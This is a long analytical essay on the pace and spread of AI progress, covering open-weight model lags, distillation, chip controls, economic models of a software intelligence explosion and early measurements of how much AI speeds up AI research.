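Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and DeepMind published Chinchilla scaling in 2022. Because both were published openly, any developer could use them, but only those with large budgets got the full benefit. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of perhaps twentyfold for someone training very small models, which is less than the improvement in hardware over ten years.

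It also changes how to read the results of Mertens and colleagues. Nearly all their models are transformers, so the benefit of a design that uses large amounts of computation well is already part of *β*. With LSTMs, a 5,000-fold increase in computation would have produced a much smaller improvement. The 88 per cent figure for GPT-4.5 therefore doesn't mean that methods hardly mattered.

A method that works best at scale can look ordinary in a small test, so researchers need large experiments to find it. Only a few companies can afford those experiments. This favours big developers even when everyone publishes, and limits what thousands of AI researchers could discover with few chips.

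Any annual rate of algorithmic progress also depends on which type of model is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each piece of text. As these models get larger, their efficiency appears to grow by 63 per cent a year compared with LSTMs, but their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at twofold, so the growth rate is zero.

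However, all the large numbers rest on a long extrapolation. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, describes extending such results by five orders of magnitude as heroic.

### The part played by data

Epoch AI attributes more of the progress to better data. In a newsletter, its researcher guesses that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls about tenfold each year, with a plausible range from twofold to fiftyfold. Almost six years separate GPT-2 from DeepSeek-V3, so a tenfold rate would imply roughly a millionfold gain. The differences between the two models' designs are far too small to explain a gain of that size.

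Training data has changed much more. Developers used to train on unfiltered web text. They now filter it heavily, add text written by other models, and build practice tasks for the skills they want. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data. Models have also kept improving over a period when training computation grew little. Better data is still an incomplete explanation for fast progress, because some studies find very fast progress even when they try to exclude models trained on other models' output.

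Deciding between the two routes requires knowing how much developers' methods differ. The usual estimates of overall progress cannot help, because many of them assume that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. According to Epoch AI, correcting this assumption could cut one prominent estimate of the growth rate by up to a factor of nine.

If improvements come mainly from data, papers and open models may spread them less than it seems. Anyone can inspect the design of an open-weight model, but its training data usually stays private. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) lists sixteen notable open releases, and none came with the full data recipe. Rivals can still copy some of the data's effect, because a model's answers reflect its training data.

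### How far behind the followers are

Open-weight models provide the best evidence of how fast followers catch up, because anyone can test them. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) takes an open model's score on an index of many benchmarks, finds the first publicly available closed model that reached that score, and counts the days between the two.

The best open model in early December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was level with Claude Fable 5.1. It was 64 days behind when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, because the count continues until a better open model appears. A lag measured on the day of release therefore can't be compared directly with one measured later. At release, earlier open models were between 71 days (Llama 3.1 405B) and 130 days (DeepSeek-R1) behind, with no clear trend.

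Other groups use different tests. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index. Mozilla compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. Two sources cover cybersecurity: *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry.

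| What the test covers | Date of estimate | Lag of the best open models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | October 2025 | 3 months on average | Epoch AI |
| General ability | May 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Length of tasks | September 2026 | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| General ability | December 2026 | 93 days; 177 for the best American model | Raschka |
| Cybersecurity | Most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months | AISI |
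| Cybersecurity | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Barry |

The two ends of AISI's range for July come from different kinds of test. The best open model was four months behind on short exercises, but almost seven months behind on a simulated 32-step attack that would take an expert about twenty hours. AISI treats the second comparison as weaker evidence because it uses fewer tests. If the difference is real, followers copy separate skills sooner than the ability to combine them over a long task. Automated research also needs that ability. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) described the gap as broadly unchanged. Kimi, whose weights were released in November, matched a closed model from June.

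The leading closed developers are closer together still. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both scored 169, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 168, and Claude Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon both scored 166. In Epoch's May comparison, eight points corresponded to about four months, so the three-point gap here would be about six weeks. This conversion is rough because the frontier moves in jumps. Google had not been this close to the front since February, so it remained competitive despite falling behind for several months.

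Claude Fable 5.2 then set a record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). About a week later, it shared the top of the index with GPT-6.2 Astra (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). Which company leads also depends on the subject. When GPT-6 Astra came out, it had the best score in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). For automated research, a lead in software may matter more than the overall ranking.

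### Mistakes in reading a lag

A gap in scores can shrink while the gap in usefulness stays large. Suppose the leader's model gets each step of a task right 99 per cent of the time and the follower's 98 per cent. If the task has 100 steps and a single error means failure, the leader's model succeeds about 37 per cent of the time and the follower's about 13 per cent.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) gives a general rule for whether a developer with a fixed training budget catches up with one that spends ever more, when both benefit from better chips and algorithms. If the measure of performance has an upper limit, like a percentage score, the gap must eventually close. Other measures, such as the length of task that a model can complete, have no obvious limit. Without a limit, the gap closes only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm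 of computation, assuming reasonably smooth growth. Hardly any measure that people care about grows so slowly.

Measuring the lag in months avoids part of this problem, because changing a test's scale does not change the date when a model first reached a given level. The lag can also grow while the gap in scores shrinks. With the growth factors of Genewein and colleagues, the leader's effective compute grows 11.25-fold each year. For a developer with a fixed budget, which lacks the 2.5-fold growth in spending, it grows only 4.5-fold. If the two start level, the second developer is about four and a half months behind after one year and nearly fourteen after three, even if both end up scoring close to 100 per cent on every test. Open-weight developers have not fallen behind like this, so they must be spending more, borrowing more of other developers' improvements, or both.

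Tests also go out of date. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against judging models from many years by a single set of benchmarks, since each benchmark belongs to a particular era. An old test may be too easy to show that one model has pulled ahead of the others.

The largest source of error is probably that public lags compare only released models. Raschka notes that a laboratory may reach a given score with a private model well before it releases a model that does so. If the leader uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, a public lag of three months corresponds to an actual lag of six.

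### What shortens a lag

Papers are the oldest way for improvements to spread, and both of the large changes that Gundlach and colleagues identify spread through them. Researchers who change jobs can pass on what papers leave out, such as which promising ideas failed. Open-weight models let developers who are behind start from a finished system instead of repeating the training.

Improvements often spread fastest through distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the output of a stronger one. Epoch AI cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the stronger model's ability but took only 3 per cent as much computation to train. Distillation may also help explain how DeepSeek came close to OpenAI's first reasoning model within months, although DeepSeek's own good research probably contributed too.

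Distillation helps followers catch up with the leader but gives them no obvious way to overtake it. Training the student costs little because someone has already paid to train the teacher, but copying alone does not take the student beyond the teacher's abilities. Many companies can therefore be close behind the leader while most of the progress still comes from the leader, so a short lag doesn't by itself prove that progress is distributed. If the leader shut down, a follower that relied on distillation would soon slow down, while one with its own research would continue. Signs of distributed progress include followers doing something first or publishing methods that the leader then adopts.

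### What lengthens a lag

Secrecy works against all these channels, but it protects some kinds of knowledge better than others. A company can keep its data recipe secret more easily than an idea that its former employees remember. It can also prevent distillation by keeping the whole model private, at the cost of the revenue from selling it.

Anthropic partly did this in April 2026, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders of computer systems so that they would have a head start in repairing software. About five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, reported that an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI could also build complete cyberattacks by itself. Limited release did not prevent a rival from reaching a similar level. One reason may be that OpenAI was selling a model almost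 as good, which makes withholding a model less effective at protecting a lead. On the cybersecurity version of Epoch's index, Mantell and Stewart list Mythos Preview at 165 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, from the same month, at 162. GLM-5.3 scored 160.

Chip controls limit what followers can do with knowledge they already have. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. Some chips still reach China despite the controls. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that trade data suggest smugglers moved chips worth $3 billion there through Malaysia.

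Chinese open models are only a few months behind, although American developers have about seven times as much computing power. A sevenfold difference is not large compared with the differences in efficiency that Mertens and colleagues found, and a national total does not show how much computing power any company puts into one model. Distillation also lets a follower avoid some of the computation. China's shortage of chips would matter more if progress came to depend on very large experiments or on running thousands of AI systems that do research, because a follower could then know the published methods and still lack the computing power to keep up.

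### The people a leader depends on

Sceptics of the centralised route also argue that an AI company cannot improve itself in isolation, because it depends on investors, equipment suppliers and customers. Each of these groups has some influence over the company, and dealing with them takes up resources that might have gone into research.

A company that spends more than it earns must keep returning to investors, who want to know what it is doing and when it will make a profit. It also needs cloud companies, chip makers and builders of data centres. A partner that supplies a company's computers can have more power over it than its own board. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023, support from Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computers, helped him return within days.

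An AI developer's customers are harder to serve than an ordinary software firm's, because every answer from a model uses computing power and most organisations need other firms to adapt a general model to their work. A leading developer that wants large revenues must therefore give many outsiders access to strong models and reserve chips for them. This slows its own research and spreads its knowledge to others. Competition also holds down prices, so a leader only a few months ahead may not be able to charge enough to avoid depending on so many outsiders.

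But a company may gain more from using its best model than from selling it. It could sell last year's model to cover its costs and keep the new one for itself. Stewart reports that OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding has already soared, so the choice between internal use and sales is real.

If a company used its AI internally, customers would be the first to lose influence over it. Internal use brings in no money by itself, and the company would still need chips, electricity and someone to pay for them. Investors might accept lower sales for a year or two if they expected a much better product at the end. In that case, the company's economic dependence on others would delay a concentrated lead but not prevent it.

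### Calculating the size of a lead

Measuring a follower's lag in months can hide a growing lead. In a simple example, AI progress has been steady, and an "old month" is the amount of progress that used to take a month. At the start of the year, a leader is three old months ahead of a follower. The leader then automates part of its research and moves at twice the old pace.

Suppose first that the follower always reaches the leader's level exactly three months later. For the first three months after the leader speeds up, the follower repeats work that the leader did at the old pace. It then doubles its pace too, because it is copying faster progress. The lag is still three months, but the leader now makes as much progress in that time as it used to make in six, so it is twice as far ahead.

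If nothing spills over and the follower stays at the old pace, the leader adds 24 old months to its original three in a year and reaches 27. The follower reaches 12. The leader is then 15 old months ahead, and the follower would need another 15 calendar months at the same pace to reach where the leader was at the end of that year.

In an intermediate case, the follower might receive half of the leader's extra progress after the same three-month delay. It would move at the old pace for three months and at 1.5 times that pace for nine, for a total of 16.5 months of progress at the old pace.

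| Extra progress that reaches the follower | Follower's position after a year | Leader's position | Gap in old months | How long ago the leader was at the follower's level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, three months late | 21 | 27 | 6 | 3 months |
| Half, three months late | 16.5 | 27 | 10.5 | 5¼ months |
| None | 12 | 27 | 15 | 7½ months |

Studies of open-weight models measure the lag in the last column, since they look back to the date when a closed model first reached the same score. With no spillover, such a study would report a lag of seven and a half months, although the follower would need fifteen months to catch up. This method understates the time needed to catch up whenever the leader has sped up and the follower has not.

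Measured lags still give a useful warning. If one developer were moving at double pace and its gains were not spreading to others, the lag should rise from three months towards seven and a half within a year. General open-weight lags have stayed at around three to four months since late 2025, and the cybersecurity lag is no longer than it was that year. This fits either the distributed route or a single leader whose gains others copy quickly. It does not rule out a leader that has recently begun holding back its best models, so observers need to find out when each company started using a model internally as well as when it went on sale.

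## Calculating how fast progress would be with one developer or many

Economists have a standard equation for how fast research improves a technology, and most recent calculations about automated AI research start from it. Ord traces it to the economist Charles Jones, who published it in 1995:

*dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)*

- ***A*** is the level of the technology. For AI it usually means algorithmic efficiency, so doubling *A* halves the computing power that a given piece of work needs.
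- ***dA/dt*** is the speed at which *A* rises.
- ***L*** is the amount of research labour.
- ***δ*** is a constant for how productive each researcher is.
- ***λ***, which is at most 1, measures how well researchers work side by side. At 0.6, ten times as many researchers make only about four times as much progress, because they duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate.
- ***β***, which is above 0, measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. At 0.5, the same researchers achieve a tenth of their original percentage growth once *A* has risen a hundredfold.

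With a fixed number of human researchers, percentage growth therefore keeps falling. Steady growth needs more and more people.

### The equation when AI does the research

Suppose AI can do all of the research, and a developer devotes a fixed amount of computing power, *C*, to running it. More efficient algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, so in suitable units *L = CA*. Putting this into the equation gives

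*dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)*

Dividing both sides by *A* gives the percentage growth rate, *δ C^λ A^(λ−β)*. If λ is greater than β, this rate rises as *A* rises, and progress accelerates without any new chips. If λ is smaller than β, progress slows. If they are equal, growth is exponential.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates the condition with a small example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that takes 18, the three doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If the three doublings instead take 2, 3 and 4.5 papers, they last 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases. Progress accelerates only if each doubling takes less than twice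 as much work as the one before, because the workforce doubles each time.

In this model, AI researchers become cheaper to run but not more intelligent. Ord therefore calls the result a "labour explosion" and treats it as something of a lower bound, since a developer could also use the research to make its AI more intelligent.

*r* has different meanings in different papers on this subject. Forethought, a research group, uses it for the returns to research, meaning the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. In this model, that is λ/β. Ord uses it for the exponent, 1+λ−β. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, *r* is 1.2 on Forethought's definition and 1.1 on Ord's. Both pass 1 when λ equals β, but otherwise they are not interchangeable. An *r* of 3 is within the published estimates for Forethought's ratio, but it is impossible for Ord's exponent, which must be below 2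 in this model because λ cannot exceed 1 and β is above 0.

### Ten developers compared with one

An invented example can show how dividing the chips among several developers affects the pace of progress. In one case a single pooled developer owns all the chips, and in the others ten developers own a tenth each. Let λ be 0.6, β be 0.5, the starting value of *A* be 1, and the pooled developer's *δC^λ* be 1 a year.

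The pooled developer's equation is then *dA/dt = A^1.1*, and its solution is *A = (1 − 0.1t)^(−10)*. Efficiency reaches ten times its starting level after 2.1 years.

A developer with a tenth of the chips has a tenth of the AI labour. Because λ is 0.6, its pace is lower by a factor of 10^0.6, or about four, than that of a single developer with all the chips. If ten such developers share nothing, each moves at about a quarter of the single developer's pace. The field also moves at that pace if they share everything but all make the same discoveries, since nine of every ten are then duplicates. If they all make different discoveries and adopt one another's results at once, their contributions add up to about 2.5 times the single developer's pace.

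| Arrangement | Pace compared with the pooled developer | Years to a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ten developers that share everything and duplicate nothing | 2.5 times | 0.8 |
| One pooled developer | 1 | 2.1 |
| Ten developers that each obtain a third of the others' results, with no duplication | About 1 | 2.0 |
| Ten developers that share nothing, or all find the same things | A quarter | 8.2 |

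In every row, each doubling of efficiency takes about 93 per cent as long as the one before, so progress accelerates. Under these assumptions, dividing the chips changes the pace of progress, but whether it accelerates depends only on λ and β.

Progress that slows over time can still be faster than progress that accelerates. If β were 0.7 instead of 0.5, progress would slow down over time under every arrangement, but the ten developers that share everything would still reach a tenfold gain in about one year, sooner than the pooled developer does when its progress is accelerating. Progress over the next few years therefore depends on the starting pace as well as on whether progress speeds up or slows down.

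The 2.5-fold advantage is better read as an upper limit than as a forecast, because the example assumes that AI researchers duplicate work within each company but not between companies. A pooled developer could get the same benefit by dividing its own AI researchers into ten independent teams. If λ instead describes duplication across the whole field, ten developers that share everything progress at exactly the same pace as the pooled developer.

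Separate companies might still make faster progress than separate teams within one company if their AI researchers think differently. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) points out that copies of one model have the same biases. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr. Ten developers with ten different models could have more variety, though less if they train their models on one another's output. Trammell expects that a single company could eventually build variety into its own AI researchers too. He also notes that AI researchers, unlike people, will presumably not leave to found a competitor. That would remove one way that results now spread.

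The short lags between real developers suggest that a good deal spills over from one to another, but they do not show how much of it is new to the developer that receives it.

The example also leaves out large training runs, which need many chips in one place. A developer with a tenth of the chips cannot run the pooled developer's largest experiment, however many papers it reads. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) adds to the evidence that the largest improvements need scale. On a small language model, three improvements that work at any size together reduced the computation needed by a factor of about 3.5. Improvements that help only at large scale, especially the transformer, have reduced it by a factor of 10 to 50 or more. Multi-query attention, a way of reducing memory use, did little for the small models on which researchers first tested it in 2019, but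 became important once models were much larger.

If most of the gains come from such improvements, dividing the chips slows progress more than the table suggests. However, Josephson's experiments used a model with only 165 million parameters, and his classification of the larger improvements relies partly on published work. He also thinks that experiments on dozens or hundreds of advanced chips may be enough to find promising methods. Ten well-funded companies could all afford such experiments, but ten thousand small groups could not.

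### Estimates of the returns to research

To estimate λ/β, researchers compare how fast software has improved with how fast the effort behind it has grown. Forethought collected estimates from several fields, most of them made by Epoch AI:

| Field | Doublings of efficiency per doubling of research effort |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
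| Learning by trial and error, measured by the data needed | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve logic puzzles | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

The figure for image recognition could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8 to 2.4. The figure for algorithms in general is much less reliable, because it is based on the growth of American programming jobs and computer science degrees rather than a direct measure of research effort.

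Forethought then raised its estimate for AI to between 1 and 4, because most of the figures leave out improvements made after a model's main training and count only getting existing abilities with less computing power, not gaining new ones. But developers made all of these gains while their computing power was growing. With a fixed stock of chips, Forethought's best guess drops to between 0.5 and 2, a range in which progress could either slow down or speed up.

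*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) later gave a similar estimate of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. The ten-developer example has the same ratio, but that does not make it a prediction, because many pairs of λ and β give 1.2. Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in its specific numbers.

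Progress would be much faster at one end of such a range than at the other. Suppose AI takes over all of the research, and the first doubling of efficiency after that takes a month. With returns of 0.7, each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the one before. Forethought calculates that efficiency would still rise about thirtyfold in slightly under a year before progress slowed further. If returns are 3, each doubling takes 63 per cent as long as the one before, so the next four would take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

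### Three kinds of intelligence explosion

AI could improve more than software. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds chip design and chip production, each with its own feedback loop. AI could design better chips, which would run more AI to design the next ones. Robots could build chip factories, and the chips from those factories could run more robots. Forethought expects developers to automate software first, because the work is entirely virtual and AI companies already have the data, and chip production last, because it requires advanced robots.

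| | Software explosion | AI-technology explosion | Full-stack explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| What AI improves | Algorithms, data and other software | Software and chip technology | Software, chip technology and the number of chips made |
| Main delays | About three months to train a new leading model | Also many months to update factories and produce the new chips | Also years to build new factories |
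| Chance that progress accelerates | About 50 per cent | About 75 per cent | About 90 per cent |
| Room to increase effective compute | About 10^12 times | About 10^18 times | About 10^23 times with energy captured on Earth |
| Who takes part | Owners of existing AI chips and algorithms, most likely in the United States | Also chip firms in places such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands | Also mining, construction and energy firms in many countries, including China and the Gulf states |

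Forethought describes all of these numbers as very rough, and the probabilities leave out regulation, war and other human obstacles. The order of the columns is more reliable than the figures. Forethought gives the slowest loop the best chance of accelerating for two reasons. Historically, each doubling of research effort on computer hardware has produced roughly five doublings in computing power per dollar, far more than the estimates for AI software. And if robots can build everything that robots need, doubling the number of robots doubles how many more they can build.

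The software explosion is the closest of the three to the centralised route, because one company could in principle carry it out with the chips it already has. Forethought thinks power could become concentrated in that company if the gains were large enough. The same equations also allow a software explosion among ten developers that share their methods, so the concentration depends on the extra assumption that the leader's results stay private for long enough to matter.

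In a full-stack explosion, the leader would depend on factories, mines and power stations that it does not own. Forethought thinks this would favour countries that have permissive rules and can expand industry quickly, and these countries may often be authoritarian. Power would be spread among more countries and companies, but they would not necessarily be more careful with it.

One of Forethought's scenarios combines the two routes. Software improvements raise effective compute about a thousandfold in a rapid burst and then slow down. Further progress has to wait for better chips and more factories, and a company that led during the burst could lose its advantage during the slower period that follows.

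### Why generation time matters

When the exponent in the equation is greater than 1, *A* becomes infinite on a definite date. In the ten-developer example, this happens after ten years for the pooled developer, four years for the ten that share everything, and forty years for the ten that share nothing. Ord doubts that anyone in the field takes such a date literally. The usual view is that the equation fits for a while and then something stops the growth.

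Ord's own objection applies earlier in the process. AI improves in steps, but the equation treats improvement as continuous, as if each tiny gain immediately helped to produce the next. Each step takes one generation time, because a new model needs design, training and testing before it can work on its successor.

If the generation time stays the same, only a finite number of steps can happen before any given date. Each step brings a finite gain, however large, so the total is finite too. Ord proves that a vertical asymptote, where the curve becomes infinitely steep on a particular date, needs both of these conditions:

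- The generation times must shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to a finite period.
- The gains must add up to an unlimited total.

An example by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff meets both conditions. In it, AI systems working as researchers double the speed of computers in two years. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. If the generation times were instead 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on, their sum would grow without limit, and there would be no asymptote however large the gain at each step.

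If the pooled developer's gains arrive once a quarter instead of continuously, its efficiency rises about nine-million-fold in ten years, the point at which the continuous equation reaches infinity. Growth without an asymptote can therefore still be faster than anything people have experienced.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that the generation time can approach zero. A developer can rewrite the instructions around a model in seconds, but useful changes of this kind soon run out unless the model itself improves. Training takes months, and new methods of making chips can take decades. He thinks growth could plausibly begin at its present exponential rate, speed up as AI takes over from people, settle at a much faster exponential rate when the generation time cannot get any shorter, and finally level off.

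A developer has some control over the length of the loop. In Forethought's example, a developer whose training becomes thirty times more efficient could use a factor of three to shorten training runs from two months to about twenty days, and the remaining factor of ten to train a larger model. Competition would push the developer toward shorter runs, because a model that takes months to train could be out of date by the time it is ready.

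Shorter generations would also make the lag between developers more important. With weekly generations, ten developers that publish everything three months late would behave for most purposes like ten that share nothing. Ord suggests requiring leading developers to report their generation times.

He also warns against reading too much into a short run of data. If monthly growth rose from 10 to 20 to 30 per cent, progress would be faster than exponential, but it would not lead to an asymptote if the pattern continued. Progress could be dangerous without an asymptote, since even a constant tenfold speed-up could be dangerous without changing the shape of the curve.

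### Whether a shortage of experiments would stop the acceleration

All of these calculations assume that extra AI researchers remain useful when the number of chips stays fixed. But researchers need chips to test their ideas. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) counts this among the strongest objections to a software-only intelligence explosion.

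Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, careful thought can make up for a shortage of experiments. If it is below 1, extra thought helps less and less, and the number of experiments caps useful research effort.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) derives how the condition for an explosion depends on σ. If σ is above 1, λ must exceed β, as before. If σ is below 1, β must be negative, which means that each discovery makes the next one easier. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, because human researchers could then have produced an explosion by themselves.

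They then tried to estimate σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies responded by using far more computing power per researcher, that suggests one can replace the other. This method gave a σ of 2.58, well above 1.

But leading models also grew, so a test at close to full scale needed more and more computing power. Whitfill and Wu allowed for this and estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. The same data therefore support an explosion or rule it out, depending on whether the scarce resource is computing power or large experiments.

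The estimates rest on only 27 yearly observations. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company's research computing was always a third of its training computing. If that fraction changed much over the decade, the second result could be badly wrong.

The disagreement is mostly about how large a useful experiment has to be. Forethought argues that better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more of them. Whitfill and Wu point out that better algorithms also make the leading model more powerful for the same computing power. If every experiment has to match that model's scale, the number of experiments does not rise. Forethought replies that small experiments can often replace large ones. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. AI researchers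 could also fix faults in an experiment before running it and stop it as soon as the result was clear.

That is a good answer for improvements that work at every scale, but it is much less convincing for those Josephson found useless or even harmful in small models. AI researchers might learn to recognise such cases from theory, but nobody has shown that they can.

### How the 2026 models treat the bottlenecks

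Whitfill returned to the question with eight other economists in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). Their method doesn't require choosing a value for σ. They multiply three quantities: the returns to research, the increase in research effort from a more capable model, and the increase in capability from more efficient algorithms. If the product is greater than 1, progress accelerates without extra people or chips. A shortage of experiments, data or human judgement lowers one of the three quantities.

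They set the returns to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which a model gains about 6.5 points when effective compute rises by a factor of 2.7. On these figures, progress keeps accelerating on its own if each extra point makes research at least 15 per cent more productive. They roughly estimate that each point gained since early 2025 has made research 9 per cent more productive.

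Both the 9 per cent estimate and the 15 per cent threshold are uncertain, so the gap between them is only weak reassurance. If algorithmic efficiency has been growing tenfold a year, as one of Epoch AI's researchers guesses, and research effort still triples, the returns to research are about 2.1 and the threshold falls to around 7 per cent. The 9 per cent comes from Anthropic engineers' reports of their own productivity, which Cunningham and colleagues think are very likely too high. They also expect the effect of each extra point to be growing. The calculation is therefore more useful for showing what needs measuring than for deciding whether an explosion has begun.

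Their paper also explains how an acceleration could start and then stop. Suppose that building a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if the cost of that process falls to nothing, overall efficiency no more than doubles. This growth spurt would end unless AI also learned to improve the other process. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models a similar distinction. Greater efficiency gives more AI research from each chip, while greater capability reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. Since the tasks complement one another, making AI cheaper does little for the ones it cannot yet perform.

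There is some evidence for such limits. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare AI agents to robots in an orchard that pick the low-hanging fruit. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment in which an agent tried to speed up the training of a small language model. It found improvements cheaply at first, but its progress nearly stopped after it had spent a few thousand dollars. Human experts kept finding improvements for roughly $2,500 per 1 per cent of extra speed. This was one run on one problem, and more capable agents may be able to find harder improvements.

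Trammell also questions the standard equation's fixed value of λ. If λ stayed at 0.6 however large the team, enough engineers could double a factory's productivity in ten minutes. In practice, engineers would have to identify, install and test improvements over several rounds, and a larger team cannot do all the rounds at once. Trammell therefore adds a limit on how many researchers can usefully work in parallel. If better technology raises this limit as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, the usual result holds. If the limit rises more slowly, an explosion may come later, or AI may raise the growth rate only once. Nobody has measured which of these cases applies to AI research.

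Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* makes a more practical objection. Much AI research involves examining messy data and following hunches, and a good test score is a poor guide to whether a new idea is worth pursuing. It also suggests watching how companies use their chips. If research were making further research much faster, companies should be moving chips from customers to internal use. There has since been some shift towards internal use. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's July 2026 report that the share of its research computing used for internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. That share may have started very small, and the chips need not have come from customers, so this is only weak evidence of a strong feedback loop.

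Companies can also ease a bottleneck by buying more chips and data. Better models bring in more revenue and investment to pay for them. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in a larger version of their model and note that it could sustain an acceleration even if software alone could not. However, this loop works more slowly.

In a note for METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, Whitfill and Cunningham found no overwhelming evidence for any of the proposed bottlenecks. They could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

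A shortage of experiments would not clearly favour either route. It would make it harder for one company to pull far ahead of the others within months, because even a million AI researchers would have to wait for results. But it would also increase the advantage of whoever owns the most chips. The most likely result would be a few very large developers that stay fairly close together, with smaller groups contributing mainly improvements they can find and test with little compute.

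## Measuring how much AI already speeds up AI research

Research acceleration is how many times faster AI capabilities improve than they would without AI's help in research. Nobody can observe it directly, because no company does the same research without AI for comparison. Researchers instead measure related things, such as how many tasks AI completes, how much faster staff think they work, or how quickly test scores rise. These measures can differ widely even at one company. In October 2026, Anthropic's staff thought AI made them about twelve times faster at their own work, while outside evaluators estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

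### Counting completed tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) examines research tasks that staff gave to AI agents and that would take a person two to four hours. It estimates that the agents completed 46 per cent of these unaided in October, up from 23 per cent in March. They succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that required writing the code that serves models. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices.

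The time an agent saves is not proportional to its success rate. Suppose researchers give an agent 100 tasks that would each take a person three hours, and spend half an hour checking each result. If the agent completes 23, people still spend 231 hours on the other 77 tasks and 50 hours on checking, for a total of 281 hours instead of 300. If it completes 46, the total drops to 212. Doubling the success rate therefore raises the speed-up on these tasks from about 1.07 to 1.42. The speed-up for research as a whole would be smaller if the slowest step was something else, such as waiting for a training run.

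Staff also choose which tasks to give the agents. They may assign harder tasks as the models improve, which would hide some of the progress, or learn to avoid tasks that agents fail, which would exaggerate it.

Records of real work are a useful check on benchmarks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the length of tasks that AI completes inside OpenAI and Google with the length predicted from benchmark scores. At an 80 per cent success rate, the predictions were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google.

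### Code output and staff surveys

Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity, not quality. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, nevertheless calculated that coding agents alone must have made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. Kwa assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before, and some of his colleagues disagree with the conclusion. The result also depends on how much extra code helps research. An eightfold rise is three doublings, so research output doubles if each doubling of code adds 26 per cent to it, but rises by only a third if each adds 10 per cent.

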